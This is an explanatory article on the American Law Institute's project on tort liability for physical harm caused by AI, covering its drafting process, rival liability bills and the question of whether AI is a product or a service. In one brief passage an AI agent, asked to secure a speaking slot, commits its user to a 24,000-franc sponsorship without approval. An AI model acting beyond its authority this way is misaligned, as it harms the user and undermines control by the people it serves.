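# The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for artificial intelligence

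## How the project began and how it is being written

*Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is a project of the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors in the United States. It addresses who should pay when an AI system injures someone or damages property. The ALI's governing Council approved the project in October 2024. Mark Geistfeld, a professor at New York University School of Law, leads the drafting, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School assists him. So far the work consists of early drafts, which the ALI shows only to its members and the project's participants. Outsiders know the drafts' contents only from the drafters' public statements and short notes in the ALI's newsletter.

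### Tort law in one example

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully harmed them. In the United States it is mostly state law, and most of it is common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than statutes, which legislatures pass.

Suppose a toaster catches fire and burns a kitchen. If a guest had pushed it under a curtain and left the room, the kitchen's owner can sue the guest for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, and the court will examine the guest's conduct. If the wiring was bad, the owner can sue the manufacturer or the shop under products liability, the branch of tort law that makes commercial sellers answer for harm from defective products, and the court will examine the toaster. If a wire came loose at the factory, the manufacturer owes compensation however carefully it inspected its toasters. Liability for harm without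 proof of carelessness is called strict liability.

Products liability is only partly strict. When the complaint is about a product's whole design or a missing warning, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to the negligence question. Strict liability also applies beyond products. *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay for the magazine *Noema*, gives the examples of rubble from someone's blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous, and anyone who engages in them must pay for the harm, however careful they were.

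Civil liability is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that the prospect of losing or settling lawsuits can push leading AI companies towards safer practices.

### The American Law Institute

The ALI is based in Philadelphia and is more than a century old. It cannot make law, but it publishes works about the law, two kinds of which are relevant here.

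A Restatement sets out the law on a subject as decided cases have established it, mainly for courts. Where courts disagree, the drafters choose the rule they think best and explain the choice in comments and notes. The ALI's director, the retired federal judge Diane Wood, described the job in those terms in the summer 2025 issue of *The ALI Reporter*, the institute's quarterly newsletter. The ALI writes the other kind of work, Principles, mainly for legislatures, government agencies and private bodies, often as recommended practice. It also addresses Principles to courts when a field is too new to have much established law.

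Neither kind binds a court. Judges follow an ALI text when it persuades them, and a great many did so in products liability. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Geistfeld said that American strict products liability grew out of a single provision of the ALI's second Restatement of torts, section 402A. That provision filled about 14 pages. Over the next three decades, courts decided so many cases in the field that the ALI's later Restatement of products liability ran to more than 300 pages. Most of the case law therefore came after the ALI's text, which is relevant to the AI project because its subject has hardly any cases.

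### From a conference in Palo Alto to a project

In the same interview, Geistfeld described how the AI project began. After the release of ChatGPT, he said, people at Carnegie and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worried that AI companies were not taking safety seriously enough. The companies also seemed to assume that no legal framework would apply to them until Congress passed a law. Carnegie and RAND therefore hosted a conference in Palo Alto, California, for industry insiders, and invited a few tort scholars. In Geistfeld's paraphrase, the scholars told the companies "you're subject to tort liability right now", and that careless companies would have to pay damages. The conference was about making AI safe, and one of its many panels covered tort law.

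Some of the industry people came away wanting a clearer statement of what the law required of them. Geistfeld then wrote a proposal for the ALI with people from the industry and Carnegie. He did not say who they were or how much of the proposal was theirs.

Two details of Geistfeld's account are unclear. He placed the conference in the fall after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so he probably meant autumn 2023, though he could have meant the weeks straight after the release. He also referred to the "Carnegie Foundation", and several institutions bear Andrew Carnegie's name. He most likely meant the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, but this is a guess based on its president's links to the subject. Its president in October 2023 was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Stanford law professor and California Supreme Court justice,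 who discussed AI safety that month in The Lawfare Podcast's *Tino Cuéllar and Hadrien Pouget on AI Safety* (2023). Cuéllar is now listed among the ALI project's participants, with Anthropic as his affiliation.

On 22 October 2024, the ALI announced the Council's approval in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Wood said the project was starting then because AI was expected to spread through many industries over the next decade. She said common-law principles could guide decisions where no statute applies and help avoid conflicts between federal and state law.

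The announcement also limited the project to physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. The project leaves out copyright infringement, defamation and invasion of privacy because the ALI has separate Restatement projects on those subjects. The Institute left open the possibility of a wider approach later.

### Principles in the form of a Restatement

A Restatement is based on decided cases, and in 2024 there were too few. Geistfeld said in the announcement that courts were seeing their first lawsuits over chatbots and other generative AI, largely about copyright and privacy. The project excludes those harms, so the drafters had even less to work with on physical injury. In 2026 he still thought that a Restatement would have been "overly skeletal". A lack of cases had also led the ALI to leave open, in its products liability Restatement of the 1990s, whether software counts as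 a product.

Principles do not need that foundation. Even so, the AI project looks on the page like a Restatement. Each section opens with the black letter, a short formal statement of the principle. Geistfeld's sketch of the first one was that common-law principles of tort liability apply to AI models and systems. Comments follow, with hypothetical cases to illustrate how the principle works, and after them come the Reporter's notes. ("Reporter" is the ALI's word for the scholar who drafts a work.)

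The AI project differs from a Restatement in its notes. A Restatement's notes collect the decisions that support the rule, whereas in the AI project, Geistfeld said, "we're actually just reasoning our way to these conclusions". The reasoning starts from the ALI's multivolume third Restatement of torts, which has well over a thousand pages of rules and supporting cases, and is used to work out what those rules require when an AI system causes harm. Geistfeld presents this as the ordinary legal work of adapting existing law to new facts, not as a proposal about what the law ought to be.

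A sceptical judge can test a rule in a Restatement by reading the decisions cited in the notes, but with the AI Principles the judge will have to decide whether an argument from analogy is sound. Two careful lawyers can draw different analogies from the same Restatement.

Geistfeld considers the project's timing lucky. The ALI has been replacing its second Restatement of torts piece by piece for decades, and the new one was almost complete when he began to draw on it. Members approved one of the last parts, on remedies, in May 2026.

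### Reporters and Advisers

The ALI's director chooses the Reporters. Geistfeld teaches torts, products liability and insurance, and has a doctorate in economics, according to NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld named as Reporter for ALI's new Principles of the Law*. He came to AI through self-driving cars, and in 2017 he published a long article about liability and insurance for them. He found that established doctrine could handle a crash, but working out how felt to him like a final exam on everything he knew about products liability. He also says he advised the European Commission on American regulation while it prepared the European Union's AI Act.

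Ramakrishnan, the Associate Reporter, works on torts, AI regulation, contracts and moral philosophy, according to his profile in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. His article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main legal basis for holding to account the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other products run. The article is good evidence of how one of the drafters thinks, but it does not state the ALI's position. The ALI says so in a disclaimer that it attaches to everything on The ALI Adviser, its website about current projects.

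The Reporters' drafts go first to the Advisers, experts whom the ALI appoints to criticise them. Geistfeld said there were about 60 Advisers. The ALI's project page, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, has 49 names in what appears to be the list of Advisers, so he may have rounded up, or the group may have changed.

Six of the 49 work for companies that build leading AI models: Che Chang of OpenAI, Cuéllar and Rebecca Jacobs of Anthropic, Thomas Lue of Google DeepMind, Andy Song of Google and Rob Keele of xAI. Apple and Salesforce each have someone on the list. The judges include M. Margaret McKeown and Kevin Newsom of the federal courts of appeals, Monica Márquez of the Colorado Supreme Court and Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles trial court.

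Among the practising and retired lawyers, Stephen Herman and Larry Stewart are known for representing claimants, while David Gordon of Sidley Austin and Danny Tobey of DLA Piper come from large firms that mostly act for companies. The tort scholars include John Goldberg of Harvard, Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham and Catherine Sharkey of New York University. Gerhard Wagner of Berlin, Christiane Wendehorst of Vienna and Sandy Steel of Oxford bring a European view. James Anderson of RAND, which co-hosted the Palo Alto conference, is also on the list.

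The companies that may one day have to pay under these rules helped to propose the project and now comment on its drafts. The ALI addresses this partly through a norm. David Levi, then its president, told members in 2025 that the Institute insists that they and the Advisers "leave their clients at the door". Nobody can check whether a company's lawyer does so. The number of participants offers firmer protection, as does the voting procedure, under which Advisers criticise drafts but only the Council and the membership approve them. Geistfeld thinks the group is highly representative, though not perfectly so, and that a one-sided text would carry less weight with its readers.

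Any ALI member may join a project's Members Consultative Group, which meets alongside the Advisers. Well over 200 people have joined the one for AI. They do not need to know the field, and the ALI values them as general readers, but the group also includes specialists and lawyers from Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union and the trade union federation AFL-CIO.

### Stages and timetable

An ALI text goes through four stages.

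1. The Reporters write a Preliminary Draft.
2. The Advisers and the members' group discuss it at a meeting, and the Reporters revise. This can happen several times.
3. The Council considers a Council Draft and may approve all of it, approve parts, or return it.
4. The members vote on a Tentative Draft at the annual meeting in May.

Each of these steps can change a text. When the ALI was writing its Restatement of copyright, the first draft of the fair use provisions alarmed many participants, and the Reporters started over and incorporated much of the criticism. At the 2026 annual meeting, the members approved a draft on corporate governance but sent one section back for revision.

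In a note to a sister project on debt and eviction cases, included with one version of *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the American Law Institute (ALI) explains that only participants and the Council may read Preliminary and Council Drafts. Tentative Drafts become public after the annual meeting. Once members approve one, it represents the ALI's position, and lawyers and judges may cite it until the official text appears.

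The AI project has spent its first two years in the early stages of this sequence. At a meeting on 7 March 2025, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan led a discussion of what the project should cover, according to the spring issue of the American Law Institute's *The ALI Reporter* (2025). The annual meeting that May included a morning session on the subject. Song explained the technology, a panel of lawyers discussed the disputes starting to arise, and the two Reporters introduced their plans but presented no draft for a vote.

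The Reporters' first attempt to define when AI is a product and when it is a service met with a lukewarm response, Geistfeld said, and they went "back to the drawing board". Preliminary Draft No. 2 went before the Advisers and the members' group on 26 June 2026. The newsletter that opens with Jefferson's *Strengthening the Institutions We Share*, a letter by the ALI's new president, briefly describes the draft. Along with a revised table of contents for the project's first phase, the draft contained eight sections, five from one chapter and three from another. The five were almost entirely new because the Reporters had changed the project's basic subject from computer algorithms to AI models and systems. The other three heavily revised the passage on products and services.

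The ALI scheduled a further meeting on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in Philadelphia for 30 October 2026, and the text for discussion was again to be a Preliminary Draft. The Council's autumn meeting was two weeks earlier, on 15 and 16 October, which suggests that the sections under discussion had not yet reached the Council. Earlier votes also support this inference. The Council approved drafts from five projects in October 2025, as The ALI Adviser's *October 2025 Council Meeting Update* (2025) reports, and the members voted on drafts from seven in May 2026, but the AI project was not included either time.

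This is slow compared with some of the ALI's other work. The Restatement of constitutional torts, which covers lawsuits against officials who violate constitutional rights, had its first project meeting on 13 March 2025, six days after the AI meeting on scope. It already had 12 sections to discuss, and the Council approved several of them that October. But its Reporters had decades of court decisions to draw on. The project on debt and eviction cases is a closer match because it is also a set of Principles. The Council approved its start in October 2022, and the members approved its first Tentative Draft in May 2026, about three and a half years later. At that pace, the members would first vote on AI liability in 2028.

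Geistfeld expects the whole work to take "easily a decade". Other ALI projects have taken about that long. The Copyright Restatement ran from 2014 to 2025, and a set of Principles on corporate compliance, begun in 2015, was published in print in 2025. He knows that AI will keep developing in the meantime, and says that the Reporters choose what to draft first with speed in mind. He also expects the drafts to influence courts well before the bound volume is published.

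Courts sometimes draw on a Restatement before the ALI's members have finished approving it. In *McCarter & English v. Jarrow Formulas*, a 2025 case about a law firm's unpaid bill, the Connecticut Supreme Court drew on a 2024 Tentative Draft of the Restatement on remedies in tort, which the members did not finish approving until 2026. Geistfeld said that courts cite preliminary drafts too, but the AI drafts are still closed to the public and do not represent the ALI's view. The members can next vote on a draft at their annual meeting in Houston in May 2027, but only if the Council has approved one by then.

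## The case for building on existing tort law, and the case for legislation

The argument for the project starts from the fact that people injured by AI systems can already sue, and judges will have to decide their cases under existing law whether or not the ALI's members have voted. If tort law already covers AI companies, as Geistfeld told them in Palo Alto, shelving the Principles would not free them from liability. The companies and the people they injure would have to learn the rules one judgment at a time.

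Some companies might prefer legal uncertainty, since a claimant with an uncertain case may settle for a small sum or never sue. But uncertainty also hurts careful companies, which cannot tell what precautions a court will expect.

### Reasoning from old rules

Geistfeld adapts existing law to AI by looking for the right analogy. In the Consumer Finance Monitor interview, he compared the architecture of an AI model to the frame of a car. Every design involves trade-offs between risk and function, and courts have long judged such trade-offs in products liability cases. He thinks suitable analogies exist for most AI problems, though finding them can take a lot of work.

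He rejects the alternative of inventing the best rules from scratch. He said that members would find such rules contentious and would probably vote them down, and that a court would have no reason to defer to them. He sees the ALI's expertise as the ability "to take existing legal materials and to derive sound legal conclusions".

This argument concerns what the ALI can credibly do. A legislature does not have to derive its statutes from precedent, so the argument supports the ALI's method more than it supports leaving the whole subject to judges. Geistfeld's own ideal is a combination of tort law and regulation.

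Wood hopes that shared principles will reduce conflict between state and federal law, but she did not explain how. They would most likely do so through the state courts. If judges in fifty states reason from the same text, their rules will differ less, and Congress will have less reason to override them. Congress could also borrow from the text. In the American Law Institute's 2024 announcement, Geistfeld said that the legislators and federal regulators then working on AI could benefit from principles grounded in the common law. The Principles cannot prevent preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, and Geistfeld accepts that tort law gives way in such conflicts.

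### The precedent of section 402A

The ALI has changed American tort law with a short text before, in section 402A, which complicates the claim that it only draws conclusions from existing materials. Until the early 1960s, a person hurt by a defective product usually had to prove that the manufacturer was careless or had broken a warranty. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective home power tool in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. Few other courts had gone that far when the ALI's members approved strict liability in section 402A in 1964.

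William Prosser, the Reporter, began with a 1961 draft that covered only food, for which courts had long been stricter with sellers. The next draft added products for intimate bodily use, such as cosmetics, and the 1964 draft covered all products. Under the final text, a seller was liable for a dangerous defect even after taking "all possible care", and even if the injured person had never bought anything from that seller. Most states adopted the section or something close to it within about fifteen years.

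Some scholars see this as reform from above. George Priest of Yale argued in 1985 that the change owed much to a theory academics had developed over the previous decades, that businesses should bear the cost of the injuries they cause. On this reading, the Restatement went further than the cases it was supposed to summarize. A more charitable reading is that Prosser saw where the food and warranty cases were heading and stated the rule slightly before the courts reached it. The sequence of drafts is consistent with both readings.

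Courts could and did refuse to follow Section 402A, and Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia never adopted strict products liability in tort. Elsewhere judges moved back towards a reasonableness test for designs and warnings, and the ALI's Restatement of the 1990s largely followed them. Section 402A therefore shows that an ALI text can start a body of law, and that judges will later narrow it. But the narrowing took decades, and if an AI company or injured person had a case early on, it would be decided under the first version. The AI Principles also rest on even fewer decisions than Prosser had, so "existing law as adapted" constrains them less than the phrase suggests.

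### Tort law alongside disclosure laws

Geistfeld's main example of tort law and regulation working together is a pair of state statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require the largest AI developers to disclose, among other things, the safety measures they use for their most powerful models.

A company's safety practices normally stay private until a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Disclosure laws let courts and competitors see what different laboratories are doing before anyone sues. A laboratory that skipped a precaution its rivals had all published would then struggle to argue that the omission was reasonable. Geistfeld hopes to build this into the liability rules so that companies compete to improve safety rather than cut it.

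The idea is well grounded in negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court held the owner responsible because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Published safety practices would therefore be evidence of reasonable care in an AI case, but not conclusive evidence. If every laboratory disclosed the same weak safeguard, a court could still find it inadequate.

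The disclosures may not help much in an ordinary injury case, because the state laws focus on catastrophes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws define catastrophic risk in terms of harm from a single incident. California's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A laboratory's published plan for keeping its model from helping to build a bioweapon would be strong evidence after a bioweapon attack, but it would be of little use in deciding whether a medical chatbot was safe enough for one patient. Companies may also write more cautious disclosures once they know that claimants' lawyers are reading them.

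These laws emphasise disclosure partly because an earlier attempt to impose liability failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the later focus on transparency as partly a response to the controversy over that bill, and listed developer liability among its most controversial provisions. Geistfeld finds it attractive for statutes to produce information and courts to decide who pays, and that division of labour is to some extent what remained after the veto. The veto left in place the ordinary tort law that the ALI is working from, even if one reads it as a democratic verdict against special liability for AI.

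### What a legislature can do that courts cannot

Tort law has a weakness when the possible harms are very large, because a damages claim comes after the injury. The prospect of paying damages may make companies careful, but a court hearing such a claim does not inspect a model before release. Legislators can require an inspection at that stage. In September 2026, Reuters reported that senators were discussing a statutory duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts.

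Democratic authority is another reason to prefer legislation. Liability rules set a trade-off between useful innovation and safety, which Geistfeld agrees is real. He worries that badly made rules could stifle innovations that would save lives, and he wants liability to discourage only unsafe practices. Deciding which practices are unsafe is partly a policy judgment. Voters can remove legislators who make that judgment badly, but they can't choose or remove the ALI's members. The supporters answer that a legislature can overrule a common-law rule at any time, subject to the constitution. That is true, but those who dislike the rule must then persuade the legislature to act.

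A federal statute would also apply nationwide from the day it took effect. State courts may disagree for years, and state legislatures have been adding to the differences. All fifty considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a commentary by the law firm Leake Andersson.

Judging by those numbers, legislatures can also act quickly. The ALI expects to need about a decade, and a common-law court must wait for someone to bring the right case. But moving quickly has its own risk. Geistfeld says the European Union built its AI Act around self-driving cars and similar systems, then had to pull back and try to fit generative AI into the framework. A legislature may have to amend a detailed statute to cover a new kind of system, whereas a judge can adapt a general duty of care to it in the next case.

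### The liability statutes on offer

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is the most direct alternative to the ALI's approach. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products, a question the common law has not settled, and let injured people sue developers in federal court. A claimant could win in any of four ways:

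- by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly;
- by proving that it was careless about instructions or warnings;
- by showing that the system did not match an express promise;
- by showing that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, in which case the developer's care would be no defence.

The bill covers financial and reputational injury and some kinds of mental distress, while the ALI project is limited to bodily injury and property damage. The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and any unexpected skills or behaviours the system develops, so a developer could not easily argue that an unintended behaviour fell outside the design. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

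Deployers, the businesses that put an AI system into service, would have a lighter burden than developers. They would be liable as developers are if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

The sponsors base their case on incentives. In a one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee argues that without liability "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions". But the libertarian magazine Reason warned in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

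Much of the bill's wording comes from the ALI. Its test for a defective design is whether a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks, which follows the products liability Restatement of the 1990s almost word for word. Its strict liability provision echoes section 402A, including the phrase "all possible care". This weakens the contrast between building on tort law and legislating, because the senators based their statute on the ALI's older texts, and courts would still have to decide what "reasonable care" and "defective" mean for a language model.

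Judges would also have to decide whether a claimant could avoid the bill's alternative-design requirement by choosing the strict liability claim, because the bill states the requirement only for the careless design claim. The bill would not make the law much more uniform across states, because it displaces state law only where the two conflict and allows states to provide stronger protections. It would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the claimant sued afterwards, so for past conduct it would not give companies the advance notice that people usually want from legislation.

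The bill has not advanced since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, which the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists as the last action. Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, another tracker. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

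The European Union has already legislated. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

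In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would combine liability with controls before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline in November 2026 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, a press release from Jacobs's office. They have since published a discussion draft for comment, but it is not yet a bill before Congress. Maloy is the only Republican backer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the Commerce Secretary to block dangerous models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule could be much broader than the AI LEAD Act's if claimants did not have to prove a defect or carelessness, but its reach will depend on the final wording.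 Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after enactment.

Other proposals are narrower or less developed. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

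### Doubts about the ALI itself

Even someone who wants courts to lead may doubt that the ALI should guide them. Business groups have complained for years that it favours claimants. When its members approved a Restatement on consumer contracts in 2022, the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit liability, called the ALI "an advocacy organization focused on expanding liability for civil defendants" in *Controversial Restatement Adopted by American Law Institute*. By the association's account, the members added a section on interpreting contracts in the consumer's favour even though the Reporters objected that it did not reflect prevailing case law. If so, Geistfeld may be too confident that the members would reject rules with little basis in existing law.

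Missouri's legislature responded that year with a provision that secondary sources such as Restatements are not the state's law or public policy. A court there can still find such a source persuasive, but a lawyer could cite the provision against the AI Principles.

The Copyright Restatement drew a different group of critics. In a 2019 letter, the American Bar Association warned that a Restatement of the law "as the Reporters would like to see it" would have dubious value. The Copyright Alliance (2025) quoted the letter when it renewed the criticism. In May 2025, shortly before the final vote, the bar association's intellectual property section withdrew and asked the ALI to remove the section's name from the work (*Resignation of the American Bar Association Section of Intellectual Property Law*, 2025). Others left at about the same time.

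The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026), Thom Tillis and Adam Schiff, wrote to Wood in February that more than a third of the participants in the copyright project had resigned. They questioned whether the Reporters all held one view of copyright and whether they had been free to ignore their Advisers. They also asked why the ALI had not published the work as Principles, since it seemed closer to recommendations than to a statement of existing law. Schiff has since introduced a federal AI bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

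Wood (2026) replied that 23 of more than 180 participants, or roughly one in eight, had resigned. Both figures may be right, because more than 120 of the participants belonged to the members' group, and 23 is more than a third of the about 60 others.

Wood's defence was mainly about procedure. The Reporters had changed the text many times over ten years, the drafts had come before the Council more than ten times, and both the Council and the members had approved the result knowing why people had left. Wood also wrote that the ALI takes no money from corporations, interest groups or the government, and that its Restatements are secondary sources that cannot displace a statute or a precedent.

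Not all of this applies equally to the AI project. The Reporters present their work as Principles, so nobody can accuse them of passing it off as a Restatement, and there is no federal liability statute for them to contradict. But Wood also explains in the letter that the Reporters' notes are the Reporters' work, not the Institute's. In the AI project, the notes give reasoning where a Restatement would cite cases, so the ALI will not have endorsed some of the support that a sceptical judge would most want to examine.

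The AI companies' seats among the Advisers raise the opposite worry to the tort reformers', that the text will be too favourable to defendants. But the Reporters need to know what a developer can test, monitor or change, and the companies know this best. The copyright episode also suggests that a seat does not guarantee the desired result, because organisations representing rights holders took part for a decade, objected, and lost the vote.

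In its copyright project, the ALI made the Recording Industry Association of America and the Copyright Alliance Liaisons, who speak openly for particular stakeholders. In the AI project, the AI laboratories' lawyers are Advisers, who are supposed to set their clients' interests aside. Company lawyers also served as Advisers on copyright, so this arrangement is normal for the ALI. Making the laboratories' lawyers Liaisons would let the ALI keep drawing on their knowledge and make it clearer whose interests they represent.

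Wood's safeguards depend on votes that come late in the process, so Geistfeld's remark that courts will cite "preliminary drafts" matters. Taken literally, the remark conflicts with the ALI's rules, which close Preliminary Drafts to outsiders. A judge who relied on the AI project's Preliminary Draft No. 2 would be citing a text that the losing side might have no right to read. Geistfeld was probably using "preliminary" loosely, for anything short of the bound volume. The Connecticut court in the case about the unpaid legal bill used a Tentative Draft, which is public.

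## How the drafts apply tort law to AI companies

Geistfeld gave the fullest public account of the drafts in his interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, a few weeks before the Advisers met to discuss Preliminary Draft No. 2. The Reporters may have changed some details since then.

### Which harms and which companies

The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it excludes the copyright, defamation and privacy claims that the ALI handles elsewhere. It also seems to exclude purely financial losses. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a March 2026 suit in which the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a person who had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. The insurer alleges interference with a contract and the unlicensed practice of law, neither of which is a physical injury. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to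 get him a speaking slot at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The project would also exclude his loss, though it would cover a death after conversations with a chatbot.

The Reporters are starting with the companies that supply AI. In the opening section, they provide that common-law tort principles apply to AI models and systems, and they give working definitions of both terms. The next section imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" a model or system. "Releases" seems to cover a laboratory that lets anyone download its model for free. In the American Law Institute's 2024 announcement, Geistfeld listed open-source code among the features of AI likely to raise hard questions, but his main concern is commercial distribution. The Reporters will address the liability of people who hurt others by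 using AI in what he calls "round two", and ordinary negligence law applies to those people in the meantime.

### Product or service

A claimant with a physical injury will usually allege both negligence and products liability, so the court has to decide whether the AI system is a product. In his casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2025) calls this the "predicate question". If the system is a service, the claimant has to prove carelessness.

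For decades courts barely had to think about whether something was a product or a service. Things people could pick up were products, and legal or financial advice was a service. Geistfeld recalled a case from a few years ago in which New York's highest court noticed that it had never defined "product" because it had never needed to.

The Reporters therefore had to work out why tangibility mattered. Geistfeld argues that it mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are fixed in the object it sells. An engineer can take a toaster apart and judge it without knowing how the factory's managers behaved. A client who complains of bad legal advice has no such object to examine, so the court looks at what the lawyer did. On this reasoning, a trained AI model could be a product even though it is intangible, because the developer's choices are fixed in it and testers can measure how it performs.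 A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers is harder to classify, since the company can change it at any time.

AI systems are harder to classify as products because they produce information, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. One federal appeals court declined to extend strict liability to the words and pictures of the game Dungeons & Dragons. In lawsuits over social media, some judges have treated information as a service when the claim concerns its content, but as closer to a product when the claim concerns how the platform delivers it. Geistfeld likens the delivery to the cover of a book.

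Courts have been inconsistent in distinguishing products from services. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook more like a service. The same year a federal court in California declined to classify whole platforms and examined their features one by one, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California social media addiction case that a jury decided in March 2026, the claimants won on negligence and the court would not extend products liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Geistfeld, however, mentioned newspaper reports that recent verdicts over social media addiction came from products liability suits.

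The best-known AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a chatbot app for her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving the chatbot's characters human mannerisms.

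A chatbot's mannerisms are harder to separate from content than an age check is, because the chatbot displays them in the words it writes. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between such features and content illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would confine products liability to physical goods. His criticism is stronger than his alternative, under which the software that controls an insulin pump might count as part of a product if a company sold it inside the pump, but not if the company sold it separately.

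*Garcia* settled before an appeals court could review the ruling (scenarica, *The Warning Label*), so it remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case. In other cases, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service". In October, in suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which supports OpenAI's position.

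Geistfeld objects to the split because an AI model gives its users only information, so if all information is a service, no AI system can be a product. When a diagnostic tool reports "no tumour" on the scan of a patient with cancer, the error is in the content. The Reporters therefore need a theory of which kinds of information count as products. Their first attempt had the lukewarm reception described earlier, but Geistfeld said the discussion had identified the ambiguity that worried people. By May 2026 he felt "pretty comfortable" with the new version, though he did not say which kinds of information it treats as products.

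Older cases suggest one possible way to decide whether an AI system is a product. Several courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court compared these charts to a compass and contrasted them with an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It refused to hold the encyclopedia's publisher strictly liable to readers who had relied on the book and eaten a poisonous species. The court added that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. By that test, a tumour detector resembles a chart, while a chatbot talking to someone about grief is closer to the encyclopedia.

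A statute can classify software as a product in one sentence, as the European Union's directive does, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). But Geistfeld says people working on the issue in the EU are struggling with it too.

### What counts as a defect

If an AI system is a product, a court must still decide what counts as a defect in it. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* summarises an article on this question that Geistfeld published in July 2026. The view is Geistfeld's own, not the ALI's.

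The products liability Restatement of the 1990s defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. An airbag's design specifies the physical conditions that should trigger it. If the airbag follows the specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But AI developers often write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer then departs from the intended design, so the developer is strictly liable however well it built the system. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

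He would avoid it by returning to what he sees as the original meaning of section 402A, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than consumers expect. Consumers who receive an adequate warning do not expect a filter to catch everything.

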